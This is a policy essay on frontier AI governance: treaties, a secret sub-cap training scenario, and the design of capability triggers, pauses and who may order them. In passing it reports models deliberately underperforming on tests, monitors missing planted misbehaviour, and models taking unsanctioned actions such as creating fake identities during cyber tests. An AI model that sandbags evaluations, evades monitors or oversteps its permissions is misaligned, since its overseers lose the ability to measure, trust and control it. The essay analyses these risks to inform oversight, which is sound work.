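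The plans that depend on Chinese cooperation look more realistic than they did in 2025. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that China's economic planning agency also promised that month to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

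These statements show the concern about losing control that MIRI's treaty needs, but neither commits China to stop. Beijing could want strict safety rules and still want to lead. In one practical step, Amodei notes, the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is far from a treaty with inspectors in each other's data centres, but it could give the two governments the early experience of sharing information that MIRI's staged version would begin with.

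### A secret system below the cap

Suppose a small company discovers a far more efficient training method and builds a superintelligence with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. It tells nobody. Sixteen H100s could do the training in about a year:

(5 × 10^23) / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 3.1 × 10^7 seconds

They would fit in two servers, and under MIRI's treaty nobody would have to register them.

MIRI's rules would still make the project illegal. The company would need permission for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, its method is not on the approved list, and the research behind it would probably be forbidden. Officials would also presume that unauthorised training beyond the treaty's limits was an attempt at superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to prove what the system could do. If the method needed less than 10^22 FLOP, only the research ban would still apply.

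Aguirre's plan would do much worse. The training run is 2,000 times smaller than the cap and too small to require registration. The company could also escape strict liability for the most dangerous model in the world, because an exemption meant for small, harmless models covers developers who stay well below Aguirre's caps and supply credible estimates of the computation they used.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the Future of Life Institute's tiers would apply whatever method the company used, because they depend at least partly on what a system can do. California law would not treat the model as a frontier model, because training it took less than 10^26 FLOP. In Europe, the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

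Rules that cover the system are useful only if somebody discovers it. Evaluators inside a leading company would have a good chance of noticing an unexplained jump in test results, but a startup that no regulator considered a frontier developer would have no evaluators. Deterrence would also fail, because spies and satellites would see almost no sign of two servers.

The company might reveal itself when it deployed the system. Sixteen chips can run only a limited number of copies, so a system that needed thousands of copies to be dangerous would need many more chips, and buying or renting them would attract attention. The company would not have to buy or rent more chips if the system was already dangerous on two servers or could break into other people's computers.

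Laws and treaties can also protect employees who report violations. MIRI's draft would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum abroad. California's law also protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. For a small, secret project, these protections may matter more than any limit on computation, because an employee with doubts could be the only person able to warn a regulator in time.

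## How could a trigger be written so that it works in practice?

A trigger obliges someone to act on an employee's warning, which otherwise achieves little. But a company can take its own threshold seriously and still leave much undecided. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defines its Critical level for cyberattacks in August 2026, just as Astra seemed to be reaching that level. Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the threshold and would soon go on general release, with its strongest hacking abilities reserved at first for trusted testers. Those restrictions may have been enough, but OpenAI had not fixed in advance what evidence would justify a release, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging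 the decision.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what to measure, how often, and who measures it. It sets a warning level, a threshold, and an action with a deadline, and it names the person who can order that action. It also states what the developer must publish, when work can resume, and what happens if the developer breaks the rule.

The British government has recommended that thresholds rest on "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this advice and reviews criticism that company frameworks fall short of it. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that careful readers could interpret differently.

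Pistillo would replace such phrases with a standard list of precursor capabilities for each danger. Regulators could treat these capabilities as "penultimate redlines". But a new international standard usually takes about three years to develop. If the leading model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 14 points a year, it would gain 42 points in that time. Pistillo therefore suggests that developers start with a quicker agreement among themselves, which standards bodies could later improve.

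Nuclear engineers have long kept the warning level separate from the threshold. US rules set safety limits for a reactor and require automatic protection that starts early enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a limit. Engineers calculate the gap between the two levels from instrument error and the time the equipment needs to respond. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the regulator and wait for permission to restart. AI has no equivalent of the physics behind those limits, so nobody can calculate the test score at which a model becomes uncontrollable. But the method for setting the gap still applies once somebody has chosen a threshold.

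An order to stop should have a deadline, but permission to restart should depend on evidence rather than on elapsed time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay can guarantee this.

### An illustrative commitment

The commitment in this table is an illustration. No company or government has adopted it, and all its numbers are placeholders. It assumes a law that makes the developer's promise binding.

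| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The developer's highest score on the Epoch index, the speed of its AI progress compared with 2024, and the share of planted misbehaviour that its monitors miss. Internal models count, and agents that can communicate count as one system. |
| Frequency | Every three months, and before any new model first uses tools |
| Tester | An outside assessor that the regulator chooses and pays, with the same access as the developer's staff |
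| Warning level | A score of 179, progress at twice the 2024 speed, or monitors that miss 5% of planted misbehaviour |
| Threshold | A score of 190, progress at four times the 2024 speed, or monitors that miss 20% |
| Action | At the warning level, stop all training that raises capability unless the regulator has accepted a safety case for continuing. At the threshold, also isolate the model and use it only for safety tests. |
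| Deadline | Two months after a result at the warning level; 24 hours after a result at the threshold |
| Who can order it | The developer's safety officer or the head of the regulator, each acting alone |
| Publication | The scores and any order to stop, within seven days. The regulator receives the full findings at once, without redactions. |
| Resuming | After the regulator accepts a safety case for the next stage, which may raise the score by at most five points |
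| Breach | A fine of 10% of annual revenue, a ban on further frontier training, and personal liability for anyone who hides a result |

The illustrative text includes a publication clause because redactions can prevent readers from checking a verdict, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A developer could keep its methods secret from competitors but would have to publish its scores.

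Anthropic, which has already met its own similar threshold for AI-run research, would probably start at the warning level. It would then have two months to present a safety case or stop.

### How far below the threshold should the warning be?

The gap between 179 and 190 comes from a simple calculation. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. The next test is three months away, and the order to stop may take another two months to have effect. The developer can keep improving its models for five months before it has to stop. If the index rises 14 points a year, the growth in that time is

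14 × (3 + 2) / 12 ≈ 5.8

or about 6 points. Adding 5 points in case a new model turns out much stronger than expected gives a gap of about 11. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the same calculation gives

28 × (3 + 2) / 12 + 5 ≈ 16.7

or about 17.

| Growth per year | Growth in five months | Gap, including 5 points for a jump | Warning level for a threshold of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 5.8 | 11 | 179 |
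| 20 points (the rise in the record from November 2025 to November 2026) | 8.3 | 13 | 177 |
| 28 points | 11.7 | 17 | 173 |
| 67.4 points (Anthropic's steepest estimate, on its own version of the index) | 28.1 | 33 | 157 |

At 28 points a year, the warning level would be below the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November, so the warning would already be overdue. More frequent testing would narrow the gap. With monthly tests and one month to respond, the gap at the doubled rate would be about 10 points, less than the original 11.

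Several of these inputs are guesses. A growth rate of 14 points is a cautious extrapolation at best, since the record rose faster than that over the past year. The allowance for a jump matches one recent step, from 169 for GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Fable 5.2, but a developer's internal models might make larger jumps. Two months is a guess about how quickly a company and a regulator could assess a kind of safety case that nobody has yet produced. The threshold of 190 is the biggest guess. It is an arbitrary number, and setting the trigger a precise distance below it doesn't make it safe.

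The calculation also leaves out measurement error. Allowing for an error of about four points, as in Epoch's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, would widen the gap from 11 points to about 15.

Aviation regulators set limits on risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes. The same article suggests, as an example, that each frontier company could be allowed an average risk of about 1% a month of a permanent AI takeover. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, that is nearly 14,000 times the FAA's hourly limit, for a much worse outcome. Three companies at 1% a month would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months:

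1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" and defends it only by comparison with an estimated 75% risk from a race at full speed. Unlike a limit on capability, a limit on risk rewards a company for making a powerful model safer. But assessors can't observe that risk and can only argue about it. A capability score is a cruder guide to danger but a much better trigger, because two assessors can get the same number.

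### At what stage should the trigger apply?

A developer learns more about a model at each stage, but the model can also do more harm.

| Stage | Evidence available | What a trigger only at this stage would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from earlier and smaller models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| During training | Tests of saved versions | Gains from later training and better tools |
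| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model | Harm during training and testing |
| Before release | All of the above, plus records of internal use | Everything the model does inside the company |

Most products face their strictest checks just before they go on sale, but this would be too late for frontier AI. On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

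A trigger that applies only when a model is released would never cover a model that its developer kept for internal use. It could encourage companies to keep their models internal, where they might be used for AI research, the work most likely to produce a superintelligence. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders, as those behind the Hugging Face attack did.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. That doesn't address the worry about internal use, although OpenAI has separate rules for monitoring its training. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

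Mills' sources are anonymous, and the article has no test results showing how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic's August risk report supports its central point. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that report described an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions. Some laws would not cover such a model. Bello points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems, which an earlier draft had covered.

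Pistillo sensibly proposes safety checks before further development, internal use and release, but "use" must be defined carefully because tests can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The illustrative commitment therefore requires a test before a model first uses tools, whether in training, an experiment or ordinary work. Until then, the model can produce text but cannot act on other computers. Forecasts made before training are too uncertain to justify a long halt by themselves.

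The AI Futures Project suggests an additional limit on internal use, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, the models used for research would be about 10 points behind them. The public would probably get each new model before its developer could use it for research, which would reverse the situation Mills describes.

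### One measure or several?

Kaplan showed that a cap on log-perplexity could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Suppose the rule had also set a capability score limit of 145, which o3 exceeded but GPT-4.5 did not. The rule would have applied to both models if passing either limit were enough to trigger it, and to neither if a model had to pass both.

The same trade-off appears in the error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three measures detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

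| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three would miss almost half of the dangerous models, which is too many if one failure could be irreversible. Requiring any one of the three is a better rule for a warning, even though more than a quarter of safe models would set it off. The developer of a safe model would then have two months to explain why the alarm was false. A false alarm would mostly take up staff time, provided that the regulator could read the safety case quickly.

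The errors would not really be independent. If one dangerous model in 20 deliberately did badly on every test, the share of dangerous models missed by the "any of the three" rule would rise from 0.8% to about 5.8%. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce this share. The measures should therefore draw on different evidence, such as test scores, the speed of the company's research and records of what its monitors missed. A model that hides its ability in a test may still reveal it by doing six months of research in three months.

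### Ways around the commitment

A developer could stop at a score of 178 and avoid every duty. A limit is partly meant to have this effect, because a company that stays at 178 has stopped making its models more capable. But 178 may not be safe, or the true score may be higher. When the margin of error includes the warning level, the assessor should treat the model as having reached that level. OpenAI treated Astra in much the same way in August.

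Weak testing is harder to prevent. Bello reports that METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours on its time-horizon scale, while warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model's abilities exceed what a test can measure, the model can keep improving without a visible change in its score. A test that can no longer distinguish between models should therefore itself count as a warning.

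Developers could also train models to underperform. To detect this, the AI Futures Project would have auditors give a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden skill. Auditors would also use AI to search the company's records for signs of sabotage. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also want auditors to read the training data and algorithms. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating but warn that some cases would be ambiguous. For example, a company might change its training objective for good technical reasons and get a worse score as a side effect.

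So far, the commitment would still let a developer redefine the threshold, as Anthropic did with its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The French nonprofit CeSIA, quoted by Bello, concludes that a safety floor each lab can move on its own "isn't a floor". A further clause could let the regulator tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after six months' public notice, and never while a developer is under an order to stop. The drawback is that a badly chosen threshold would hold back a harmless model for at least six months.

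A developer could also get around a limit by combining smaller systems. The commitment treats agents that can communicate with each other as one system, but nobody has established how to score 10,000 agents together on the Epoch index. An assessor could test groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 and extrapolate. If a model scored 170 alone and each tenfold increase in the group added 3 points, 10,000 copies would score 182, well above the warning level. The trend might not hold for larger groups, and organising the agents better could raise the score more than adding copies would.

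Progress can also build up during a halt if a company saves new training methods until the limit rises. At 14 points a year, six months of saved progress would come to 7 points, more than the commitment allows in one jump. The commitment therefore lets capability rise by only 5 points at a time after a halt. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods, though they think a limit without this addition would still be better than none.

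The commitment is weakest when a rival does not join. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks. A company that stops alone may likewise lose the work to a competitor without making anyone safer.

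*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, would have every frontier developer pause certain research when tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A law could achieve this within one country by requiring immediate tests of every other company's models when one company's model reaches the warning level. The leading models have similar scores, so the others would probably be close to that level too. Voluntary agreements between rivals to hold back their products may break competition law, a problem that a legal requirement would avoid.

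No national law can stop a developer abroad. During a five-month halt, a foreign rival whose models improved by 14 points a year would gain about 6 points. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. The project would let the US government relax its limits if China sped up. Such an exception may be unavoidable, but officials should have to publish their evidence and decide each case separately. An automatic exemption would give every developer a reason to exaggerate what its rivals were doing.

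Other governments have begun to discuss a shared response. According to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting would at least bring a warning published in one country to the attention of other governments. But the governments have not agreed on the thresholds, and they would rely on someone inside the companies to tell them that a model had crossed one.

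### Should companies decide at all?

In mid-August, within days of each other, OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic argued in a published 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Each company was judging itself by its own standard while preparing to sell shares to the public, though both may have been right about their own models.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the industry should not have this power, even if its leaders mean well. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but notes that Anthropic went public despite them, and that Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf also argues that outside evaluators would not solve the problem without government backing, because they would sit beside engineers who earn several times as much, and many would eventually want those engineers'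 jobs. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Part of this criticism is out of date, because Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay, and in November Amodei called for a law that would let the government block training as well as releases. The point about evaluators' careers still applies. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying evaluators well and making them wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed, though the wait would shrink an already small pool of experts.

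Companies have also given lawmakers reasons to doubt their support for outside control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who accused technology companies of calling for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

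Companies should still make some of the decisions, because their staff see the first signs of trouble and a regulator could hardly match OpenAI's aim of reacting to a suspicious event within an hour. Governments can also misuse their power. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they dislike, which is harder to do with a rule that treats all developers' computing power alike.

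Under the illustrative commitment, either the regulator or the developer's safety officer can stop work immediately, and the officer does not need to ask the chief executive. Only the regulator can let work resume, after an outside assessor has tested the model. The commitment divides the decisions this way because a mistaken stop would delay the work, whereas a company that could restart work on its own could undo a justified stop.

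That arrangement requires a regulator with some independence from the rest of the government. The Defense Department buys frontier AI and has already penalised one supplier in a dispute over how the department could use the technology. If the officials who wanted a model also decided whether it was safe, they might lift an order for its developer to stop once the government needed the model.
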